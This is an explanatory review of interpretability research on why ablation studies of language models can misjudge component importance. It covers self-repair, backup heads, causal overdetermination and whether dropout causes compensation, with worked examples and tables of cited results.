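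The search targeted the worst cases, so 3.09 doesn't indicate the typical error. But it does show that a circuit can reproduce most of a model's performance, hold up when whole classes of heads are removed, and still omit heads that matter a great deal under other ablations.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Ablation studies assume the counterfactual theory that David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. An ablation tests the second condition by removing C and checking whether E still occurs.

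Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither throw caused the breakage, which can't be right.

Backup can arise in a network when a component's response levels off. Suppose two neurons, both with activity 1, feed a third whose activity is σ(4(A₁ + A₂) − 2), where σ is the logistic function, which never rises above 1. The third neuron's activity is 0.998 when both inputs are active, 0.881 when either one is zeroed, and 0.119 when both are. Zeroing one input therefore lowers the activity by 0.117, while zeroing both lowers it by about 0.88, nearly four times the sum of the two single effects. When units' contributions are simply added together, their single effects sum exactly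 to the effect of removing them all.

Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. In this case, called preemption, the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so the real cause fails the test. Removing both throws shows that at least one of them could break the bottle, but not which one did. Finding that out requires looking at what happened between the throws and the breaking.

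Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption, because the name movers' activity suppresses the backups' contribution. He writes that simple ablation would find the working component but miss the backup unless someone removes the working component first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns that step into a search method. But if the backup compensates perfectly, simple ablation would miss both. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because path patching holds the other heads fixed, so the backups couldn't react while the researchers measured the name movers.

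Tracing the steps between a component and the output also has problems. Lewis accepted that a cause can fail the simple test, and also counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E. Mueller answers with a standard counterexample. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had stayed where it was. Tracing a network link by link can therefore find components that the simple test misses, but it doesn't establish that each of them made a difference to the output.

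Backups can mislead ablation even when they are only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that backups seem to restore only part of what a head contributed. If they restore 70%, the remaining 30% is still large enough to notice for an important head. Mueller answers that researchers usually set a threshold for including a component in a circuit, so a head with a reduced effect can still be left out. Partial backup also distorts rankings, because a head that loses 70% of its visible effect to backups will rank below a head that contributes half as much but has no backup. In the founding example, even ablating the three name movers together had an effect of only 5%, or about 0.18 logits.

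Mueller also objects to accepting a few missed components in exchange for a manageable search, because the misses wouldn't be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will consistently miss those kinds.

He acknowledges a gap in his case. As of 2024, researchers had documented backups in large language models, but nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in one. Components with the same effect usually add to each other, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. He also notes that two components can be redundant on only some inputs. A neuron that responds to geography and another that responds to politics might both promote country names, and they would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about their own sentences. This kind of redundancy needs no special explanation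 from training, and more varied prompts may remove it.

### Whether patching escapes the problem

Activation patching can run in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. The test with the Honus Wagner prompts used noising. It replaced a component's output on the clean prompt with its output on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the answer. Like ablation, noising removes information and tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising restores information by copying the component's clean output into the corrupted run, and tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the answer back.

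The table gives the results for two components, A and B, in three arrangements. In the third, A produces the answer, and B produces it only when B receives the signal and A's output is missing.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | No change | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| Both are needed (AND) | Answer lost | Answer lost | No change | No change |
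| A works, B stands by | No change | No change | Answer returns | No change |

Restoring solves the problem of the two simultaneous rocks, since either component brings the answer back by itself. In preemption, it finds A but not B, because B was inactive in the clean run and its recorded output contains nothing to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, which fits what happens when a researcher removes one component, but restoring would still miss a backup that is completely inactive. GPT-2 Small's backups contribute a little in the intact model, so restoring them should have some effect, though probably a small one.

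Restoring has its own weakness, because it misses components that work only together. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", since its clean output already reflects everything before it. Restoring the head alone has no effect, even though removing it breaks the circuit.

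Mueller recommends a stronger test: forcing a high activation into a component when it is inactive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the simplest case. A and B both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, and the circuit containing only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit containing both. The paper concedes that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. Forcing an inactive backup to be active also shows only what it can do, which may differ from what it did on the prompt being studied.

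Removing and restoring components can therefore give conflicting results even when both experiments are sound. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two measure different quantities, and constructs cases where restoring any one component is sufficient even though removing any one changes nothing.

### How often small effects hide large roles

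In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for redundancy in the connections between components of GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They did this by comparing which connections were detected by removing and which by restoring. They classed a connection as OR if only restoring detected it, and as AND if only removing did. Connections that both detected were classed as ADDER, meaning that their effects add up. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same component, and found that removing one OR connection had little effect. The OR connections into a component nearly always came from heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

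This is close to the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller couldn't yet give an example of. But the ADDER connections contributed considerably more to the output, which supports his suspicion that most shared effects are additive and that ablating a single component does reveal them.

OR connections also make the results of a search depend on its order. Many automated methods test connections one at a time and discard any whose removal changes little. If two connections are interchangeable, such a method discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has now become essential. Chen and colleagues ran searches 30 times with different random seeds and got more consistent circuits when the search combined removing connections with restoring them.

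Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same kind of arbitrariness in five Pythia models. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, some with common tokens and others with rare ones. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The method could detect real differences, since it separated two mechanisms in small transformers trained to follow two different rules. A single search like this finds one of several workable circuits, so a component's absence from that circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component.

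A small effect is not always a sign of redundancy. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that GPT-2 still got 98% of prompts right on the indirect object task after researchers removed fifteen features, each of which responded to a particular name. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways. But removing one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and did almost nothing on the rest. If most prompts used other names, accuracy would have stayed high without any backup.

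Evidence of *redundancy* has to come from removing several components together. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing single units barely changed its model's predictions, but removing a whole block of them did more damage than the sum of the individual effects. It recommends simultaneously removing a feature from all the units that carry it.

Sometimes a search for backups finds none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits in four models for distinguishing living from non-living things. After deleting each circuit's connections, the researchers ran the same search on what remained, and the circuits it found reproduced almost none of the behaviour. The method found no compact second circuit in any of the four models, though it could have missed a backup spread thinly over very many connections.

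## The case that ablation is sound when its question is stated exactly

The three name movers in GPT-2 Small copy names, yet removing all of them barely lowers the logit difference. People who defend ablation see no contradiction, because the heads do the copying in the intact network, whereas the drop is measured after they are removed and the rest of the network has reacted. It is therefore a mistake to use the size of the drop as a measure of the copying.

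On this view, no hidden factor can distort the total effect that researchers measure when they ablate a component. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal structure completely, down to each weight, and can intervene on any part of it and read every value. People who study causes outside a computer can rarely do this.

### Stating the question

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to name their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. "What does this head do?" doesn't specify one. They accept an ablation as evidence that removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but not as evidence that the behaviour happens only in that circuit. Mueller also raised the problem of the two rocks, and the two positions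 are compatible because an ablation can correctly measure the effect of removing a component and still miss a cause.

A usable question might be how far the average logit difference on a given set of sentences falls if we replace one head's output with its mean and let every later component respond. Changing any part of the question can change the answer. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt finds those that deal with the language.

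The replacement value matters just as much. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ask how well a model could perform a task without a given component. Replacing the component's output deletes information about the input. It can also disrupt later components by passing them signals that indicate a different input, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant output that damages performance least. On the indirect object task, the loss from this optimal ablation was, for the median component, only 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. Most of the harm from the usual methods therefore came from the replacement rather than the missing information.

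Optimal ablation corrects for spoofing, which makes components look more important than they are, but not for self-repair, which makes them look less important. Later components can still compensate for an ablated head, so a head with a perfect backup would score zero.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers a scale for comparing replacements. Take a true statement and a false one that differ in a single detail, and let a and a′ be a component's activity on each. If the model is reading the true statement, replacing a with the value v gives a dose of

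λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. The dose is +1 if the activity stays as it was, 0 at the midpoint, where the component no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 if it takes the value for the false statement. Suppose the activity is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3. A researcher who meant to delete the information has instead pushed the component well past its value for the opposite answer. Zeroing another component might give a dose near 0, and comparing the two results would then be misleading even without any self-repair.

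### Which purposes need which quantity

Someone who prunes a network, deleting parts so that it needs less computing power, needs to know the total effect of each deletion. The other parts stay in the model, so any compensation they provide should count. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, masked each attention head in turn and measured how much the loss rose on a few hundred reasoning problems. They then deleted individual weights, sparing those in heads with large effects. With 20% of its weights gone, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.8% on a set of science questions, compared with 43.9% under Wanda, a standard method that ranks weights by their size and typical input. On school maths problems, it scored 65.4%, compared with 72.1% under Wanda.

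Several things could explain the mixed result, including the method's rough scores for MLP layers, which it derives from the heads in the same layer. But scores from single ablations are a weak guide to pruning in any case, because they miss heads that can compensate for each other's removal. The success of pruning depends on the total effect of deleting all the chosen components together.

Testing every possible deletion would take too long, so developers usually rank the candidates with a faster estimate. Ye and Zhang (2026) prove in *PruneShift* that this can fail badly even when the ranking is nearly perfect. If an estimate ranks ten candidates correctly except for swapping the best two, its rank correlation with the true ranking is 0.988. The top-ranked candidate is then the second best, which can be worse than the best by any amount.

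Developers also need to measure the total effect when they remove a dangerous capability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes testing how well an altered model keeps its desired abilities and how much of the undesired one people can still draw out of it. If a developer removes a component with a large direct effect and backups restore the capability, the removal has failed. The developer can't detect this from the component's direct effect and might miss it in an average over ordinary prompts, so they have to measure the total effect on prompts designed to bring the capability back.

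Explaining how an intact network reaches its answer takes more than measuring the effect of ablating a component. McGrath and colleagues concede that the total effect "does not fully reflect the computational structure of the intact network". They leave open whether to attribute an output to the layer that produced it or to the components that would have compensated if that layer had been ablated.

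The direct effect isn't enough for an explanation either, because it leaves out what a component supplies to later ones. Even a method that traces those connections can credit components that have no particular role in the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced credit for GPT-2 Small's output backwards through its components without removing any. Components in the earliest layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the indirect object task. On matched prompts without the task, the known circuit's components lost much of their credit, while the earliest layer kept nearly all of its credit. An explanation therefore needs to compare inputs as well as measure what a component contributes and what happens when it is removed.

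It also needs assumptions that an ablation can't establish. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the assumption that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, which backups violate. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some. They also found no such section in a larger audit of 30 papers, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely reveal one.

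### The argument from uneven importance

Ablation may be good enough to find a circuit even if it can't explain one. Rushing and Nanda argue that finding a circuit requires only separating important components from unimportant ones, not measuring the exact effect of each. They add that importance is extremely heavy-tailed, with a few components mattering enormously and most mattering very little. If so, self-repair can hide much of an important component's effect without preventing it from being classified correctly.

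Suppose three components have direct effects of 3.0, 0.3 and 0.03, and only self-repair makes their total effects differ from their direct effects. Ablating each component would then produce effects of the following sizes.

| Direct effect | 70% repair of the largest only | 95% repair of the largest only | 70% repair of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
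| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.009 |

The largest component starts out ten times as large as the middle one, so if only the largest is repaired, the order changes once repair passes 90%. At 70% repair it still ranks first, and at 95% it falls below the middle one. Equal repair of all three components never changes their order, provided the repair is incomplete.

But researchers also set a cut-off for including a component, as Mueller pointed out. With a cut-off of 0.2, the middle component drops out of the circuit if the network repairs 70% of every effect. In general, if the cut-off is t and the network repairs a fraction r of every effect, the researcher wrongly excludes components with direct effects between t and t/(1 − r). The top of this range is 3.3 times the cut-off at 70% repair and 20 times at 95%. If the components' direct effects were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders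 of magnitude, the range would contain about a tenth of the components at 70% repair and a quarter at 95%. Lowering the cut-off would help if the network repaired the same fraction of every effect, but not if the fraction varied between components.

There is good evidence that components differ greatly in their effects. Chen, Plaat and van Stein cut the connections from single components in Pythia-6.9B to all later attention heads, or to all later MLP layers, and the damage to the model's predictions ranged over four to five orders of magnitude. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that patching most heads one at a time did little or nothing, while a handful in the middle layers had a large effect. Patching the top few together recovered most of the behaviour, whereas patching the same number of random heads recovered almost none of it.

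These measurements are of total effects, so some important components could show small effects because they have good backups. But backups are unlikely to explain the whole range. Chen, Plaat and van Stein also scored how strongly each component feeds later ones, without removing anything, and those scores varied about as widely. Within a layer, the scores ranked components much as the knockouts did, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.90.

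The unevenness depends on the task, though. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in four Llama 3 models an adjustable gate. They trained all the gates together to preserve performance, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. A head is irrelevant to the task if its gate follows the pressure in both runs, and it is helping if its gate stays open under pressure to close. About 64% of heads were irrelevant for syntax and for common-sense questions. In maths, only 39.0% were irrelevant and 52.6% were helping.

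Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds and often found that different heads helped. For syntax, fewer than 2% of heads helped in every run, but around 70% helped in at least one. This is a more serious problem for the argument than partial repair. Each run could divide the heads into important and unimportant ones, but for most heads the classification depended on which others were still active. The division was more stable in maths, where 18% to 38% of heads helped in every run, depending on the model.

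McGrath and colleagues also note that compensation is typically below 100%, which leaves some signal for automated searches. But they warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If repair increases with importance, it shrinks the largest effects most, as in the table's 95% column.

Rushing and Nanda acknowledge two exceptions. Repair can fully compensate for an ablation, or even overcompensate, on some narrow sets of prompts or with some tools. If the amount of repair varies a lot between components, borderline ones may be misclassified.

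Repair is nearly complete on the indirect object task. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5% in the original study and 11% in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. This weakens the defence considerably, because researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks like this one, and evidence that repair is incomplete across ordinary text gives limited reassurance about such tasks.

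*Successor Heads* (2023) estimated how much each of several behaviours contributes to the usefulness of one attention head, and the ranking below first place differed between direct and total effect. Continuing a sequence, such as from Monday to Tuesday, came first by both measures, with 33% by direct effect and 30% by total effect. Completing acronyms and copying each fell from 11% by direct effect to just over 6% by total effect. Greater-than comparisons rose from 10% to 11%, which moved them into second place.

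### What the three views disagree about

Someone who blames dropout, someone who distrusts single ablations in any network and someone who defends them can all accept the definitions of direct and total effect. Their disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

- How much of a removed component's effect do later changes restore, and does the fraction vary between components? The argument from uneven importance fails if repair is nearly complete for the components that matter most.
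- Does dropout cause the compensation? If it does, ablations should be more reliable in models trained without it.
- Do later components respond to the damage, or did they already oppose the removed component in the intact network? If they already opposed it, the small total effect partly reflects how the intact network works.
- Do brains compensate for lesions in a way that tells us anything about networks? An injured brain can relearn, whereas an ablated network's weights stay fixed.
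- Can joint ablations and other designs find the components that single ablations miss, without testing an impossible number of combinations?

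## How much of a removed component's effect is restored

When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from the middle of a 7-billion-parameter language model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the layer had supplied. That figure is an average for whole layers, in one model, on short factual prompts. For single heads on ordinary text, the amount restored varies too much between heads and between tokens to give a comparable figure.

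### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues originally wanted to automate ablation studies. They ranked the layers of their Chinchilla model separately by direct effect and total effect. They measured both effects on the logit of the token that the intact model scored highest at the end of the prompt. They first subtracted the mean of all logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

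The rankings agreed only in late layers. In most layers and for most prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. To find out why, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effect of every later layer again. They did this for every attention and MLP layer on all 1,209 prompts.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes an example in which ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The paper acknowledges that the name isn't quite accurate, since sometimes only one layer compensates and the output still suffers on average.

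Many of the later MLP layers, by contrast, lowered the logit of the predicted token in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure, because these layers partly cancel the output of attention layers. Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7. If the attention layer is removed, the MLP layer no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The network has restored 0.7 of the attention layer's direct effect of 1.0, although no other layer has taken over its function.

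A toy model in the same paper makes the difference precise. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u, and f is the contribution of a later component that can react to x. An ablation sets x to zero.

| Arrangement | f in the intact model | f after the ablation | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | 0 | u | u |

In both rows, the ablation has zero total effect and the later component's contribution rises by u. A researcher can distinguish the two arrangements only by looking at what f was doing before the ablation.

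To measure how much the later layers made up, McGrath and colleagues defined the compensatory effect of an ablation as the sum of the changes in their direct effects:

CE = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

The sum covers every attention and MLP layer after the ablated one. For each ablated attention layer, they then fitted a straight line relating the compensatory effect to the layer's original direct effect, with one point per prompt.

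The slope of this line gives the amount restored for each logit removed. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. In the middle layers, compensation came to about 70%, counting both the growth of attention layers and the reduction in erasure. The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how closely the results followed the line, not how much of the loss the model restored. If later layers restored exactly 30% on every prompt, the line would explain all of the variance with a slope of 0.3.

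There was little correlation at either end of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, and the last layers have few layers after them to compensate.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. When the researchers ablated early layers, later attention layers accounted for more of the response. By layer 22, changes in the MLP layers predicted the compensation much better, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers that erased less. So where compensation was most predictable, hardly any of it came from the growth of other attention layers, which gave the effect its name.

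The experiment measured only what later layers add to one logit. When attention layer 20 makes up for layer 18, it may also supply the information that layer 18 would have passed to later layers, or it may only raise the logit. McGrath and colleagues point out that distinguishing these possibilities would take more detailed experiments with several ablations at once.

Rohweder and colleagues tracked this compensation through the training of OLMo-1B, an open language model, by removing each layer and measuring how the next one responded. The compensation appeared in the deeper layers early in training and in the middle layers by the end, roughly where it is strongest in Chinchilla. They also trained small transformers on artificial data and found that removing single heads gave a much clearer signal than removing whole layers. They suggest this is because removing a layer takes out several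 heads at once, whose effects on later layers may partly cancel.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They began with Pythia-1B and repeated the measurement on other Pythia models and on GPT-2 Small and Medium. They used smaller samples for other models such as Llama-7B. They tracked the logit of the token that came next in the text, which isn't always the one with the highest logit.

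Rushing and Nanda calculate self-repair as the total effect of removing a head minus the direct effect, which can give a negative number. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.8, self-repair is −0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3. They don't count this as repair, because later components contributed less without the head.

Averaged over a million tokens, the effects of many removed heads in Pythia-1B were partly restored, including some in the last layer, where only the final normalisation step could have compensated. But a head typically has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so this average mostly reflects tokens where the head contributed almost nothing. Rushing and Nanda therefore also examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect.

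This is a reasonable way to test what happens when a head is removed while it is doing its job, but it selects a different set of tokens for each head and leaves out 98% of the text. It may also raise the measured repair. When one head strongly promotes the right token, other components probably promote it too, and Rushing and Nanda expect normalisation to restore more when this happens.

Repair appeared in the later layers of all the model families the researchers tested, but it varied so widely between heads in the same layer that no single figure, such as 70%, describes all late heads. Some heads may hardly be repaired at all. The researchers' informal impression was that these include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

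Repair also varied widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted the results for 5,000 tokens. On average, the model partly compensated for the removal of two of the heads, 20.6 and 22.11, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from very little to far more than the head had contributed. When the repair exceeded the contribution of a head that was promoting the right token, removing the head raised that token's logit.

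Heads 20.14 and 23.1 showed no clear relation between what they contributed and what happened when they were removed. Head 20.14 often had a substantial direct effect, so Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may almost fully compensate for the loss of some heads. They had expected cleaner results than for whole layers, because removing a head is a much smaller disturbance, but the results were still noisy.

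Some of this variation may come from the ablation rather than from the network's response. On the dose scale from *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, replacing a component's activity with 2 gives a dose of −1 if the activity is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, but a dose of −5 if those activities are 3.2 and 2.8. Two tokens can therefore receive very different doses from what looks like the same ablation.

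### Why an average can't correct a single result

The 70% figure can't reliably correct the effect measured on a single token, because the fraction restored can vary between tokens. If removing a head lowers a logit by 0.3 and the network restored 70% of the head's effect, the head had contributed 1.0. With the same drop, the head had contributed 0.3 if the network restored nothing, and 3.0 if it restored 90%. If the network restored more than the head had contributed, the logit would rise, and a correction that assumed 70% would make a helpful head look harmful.

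The average percentage restored depends on how it is calculated, and it may not describe any individual token. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 on one token and the network restores 0.5, while on another token the head contributes 0.01 and the network restores 0.2. The percentages are 50% and 2,000%, which average 1,025%. Dividing the total restored by the total contributed gives 69%, and capping each percentage at 100% before averaging gives 75%.

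Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of a head's direct effect normalisation restores. Their averages were too extreme to interpret when the fraction restored on each token was uncapped. When they capped it and used only the top 2% of tokens, the average was about 30% for many layers. They warn that this figure partly reflects how often the repair exceeds the whole direct effect. A capped average of 30% could mean that normalisation restores 30% of the effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest.

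McGrath and colleagues' fitted line is less sensitive to tiny direct effects, because it doesn't divide by them for each prompt. At layer 23, where most prompts lie close to the line, it should give a fair estimate for another factual prompt of the same kind. The close fit at that layer doesn't justify using the line for a single head, a different task or a layer where the fit is poor.

The amount restored can change even for the same head on the same task. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied the formula to head 9.9, one of the three name movers in GPT-2 Small, while fine-tuning the model on the indirect object task. Self-repair of the head increased as fine-tuning went on, so a figure measured before fine-tuning would have been wrong afterwards.

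### Larger and newer models

The near-complete repair in GPT-2 Small made ablation look especially unreliable on the indirect object task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured repair on the same task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same text in the same order, which makes them easier to compare than models from different developers.

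A fair comparison has to remove the same amount of direct effect from each model. The ten heads that contribute most to the right name supply about 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another, so removing ten heads from each would remove more from the second. Gupta and colleagues instead zeroed heads in order of their contribution until they had removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect. If zeroing the last head would have removed too much, they only weakened it. They chose the heads using 1,000 sentences and measured the results on 2,000 others. The last column below is the share of the removed direct effect that didn't reach the output.

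| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models restored more than they had lost, so their preference for the right name grew slightly, while the three largest restored less than half. With ten heads removed from every model, regardless of how much those heads contributed, the share restored still fell, from about 80% in the smallest model to about 29% in the largest.

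These results limit what we can infer from GPT-2 Small, which is smaller than any model in the table. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the removed direct effect shows up in the output, so the effect of an ablation on this task would be much harder to overlook. But there is only one trained model of each size, and Gupta and colleagues always left intact the heads that normally lower the correct name's logit. Damaging those heads too might change the amount restored.

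Later components can respond substantially even when the total repair is small. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the direct effects of the surviving attention heads rose by only 0.07 logits in total, excluding heads that normally lower the right name's logit. Gupta and colleagues then picked out 34 heads whose contributions had increased and held their outputs at the values from the intact run. This increased the fall in the logit difference by about 0.30, from 0.58 to 0.88. They suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel in the total, but they didn't test this.

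Pythia-6.9B restored 32% of the removed component's effect, compared with about 70% in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, which is about the same size. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how much is restored. The experiments differ in almost everything else, including the task, the replacement values and whether the researchers removed heads or whole layers. The percentage also depends on the score, which in the Chinchilla experiment was the logit of a single token instead of a logit difference.

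Networks also compensate for damage milder than deletion. Gupta and colleagues quantized selected heads, storing each weight in only four bits. In Pythia-410M, deliberately crude quantization of ten heads reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits but lowered the logit difference by only 0.54. With more careful rounding, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest, with no steady trend in between. In Meta's OPT models, the share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

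*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation for a removed block depended on what the block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance. The study used an image model that combines attention with another kind of layer, and compared removing a block with random disturbances of the same size in the same place. The result makes it less likely that networks simply tolerate any disturbance of a certain size, though language models may behave differently.

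### What direct effects leave out

All the percentages above measure repair of a *direct* effect. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work, because many heads matter mainly for the information they pass to later components. Suppose an early head has no direct effect, but later heads use its information to add 1.0 to the right logit. If another early head supplies most of the same information when the first is removed, the logit might fall by only 0.1. The formula then gives −0.1 − 0 = −0.1, which looks like slight damage with no repair, although the network has preserved 0.9 of the 1.0 that the head contributed through later heads.

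Direct effects also become a less reliable guide further from the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this is why the compensating components found in earlier studies were all in late layers. The researchers instead measured total effects in four newer models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They asked each model whether a statement was true or false, then set one or two chosen neurons to the values they had for the opposite statement. Later components were free to react, but the model's preference for the correct verdict still fell by 53% to 57%. This swap does more than delete the neurons' information, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from ordinary ablations, but they show that changing very few neurons can have a large effect in models of this size.

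A direct effect can also overstate how much of a layer's output survives in the intact network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 tokens of text to measure the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, and it reached −0.4 for some pairs. In these families, each layer partly cancelled what the previous layer had added, mostly through its MLP. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

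When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the same direction as the missing one. This resembles the erasure and compensation in the Chinchilla model, but it concerns the whole residual stream, so it doesn't give the percentage restored for any particular token's logit. It also means that a layer's direct effect can include material that the next layer then removes.

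Compensation can also occur among the attention scores that determine how much weight a head gives each earlier token. The weights must sum to one, so when a researcher removes one token's score, the other tokens get more weight. If one of them carries the same information as the removed token, the head's output may hardly change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair among attention scores in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Measurements that remove whole heads can't isolate this kind of repair.

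## Whether dropout causes the compensation

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 Small has backup heads because dropout had optimised it "for robustness to dysfunctional parts". The guess could mean that dropout is necessary for compensation, so a model trained without it would have none, or that dropout is sufficient, so any model trained with it would compensate. It could also mean only that dropout adds to compensation that has other causes too.

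Self-repair can occur without dropout, so ablations in the many recent models trained without it need the same precautions as ablations in GPT-2. Dropout may still add to the effect, which could make GPT-2 an unusually bad case. Whether it does is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a measurement of self-repair in language models that differ only in dropout.

### Compensation in models trained without dropout

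McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a Chinchilla model trained without any form of dropout, and they write that this disproves the guess that dropout causes the compensation. Their result shows that dropout isn't necessary for the effect. But dropout may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which Wang and colleagues were trying to explain.

Much of the compensation in Chinchilla came from MLP layers that erased less, not from backups. But its later attention layers also contributed more in some cases, which makes it hard to defend the guess by arguing that only dropout produces backups.

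Nearly complete repair doesn't require dropout. EleutherAI trained its standard Pythia models without dropout, yet on the indirect object task, the three smallest that Gupta and colleagues tested restored more than they had lost to ablation. GPT-2 Small's resilience on the same task is therefore weak evidence that dropout caused it.

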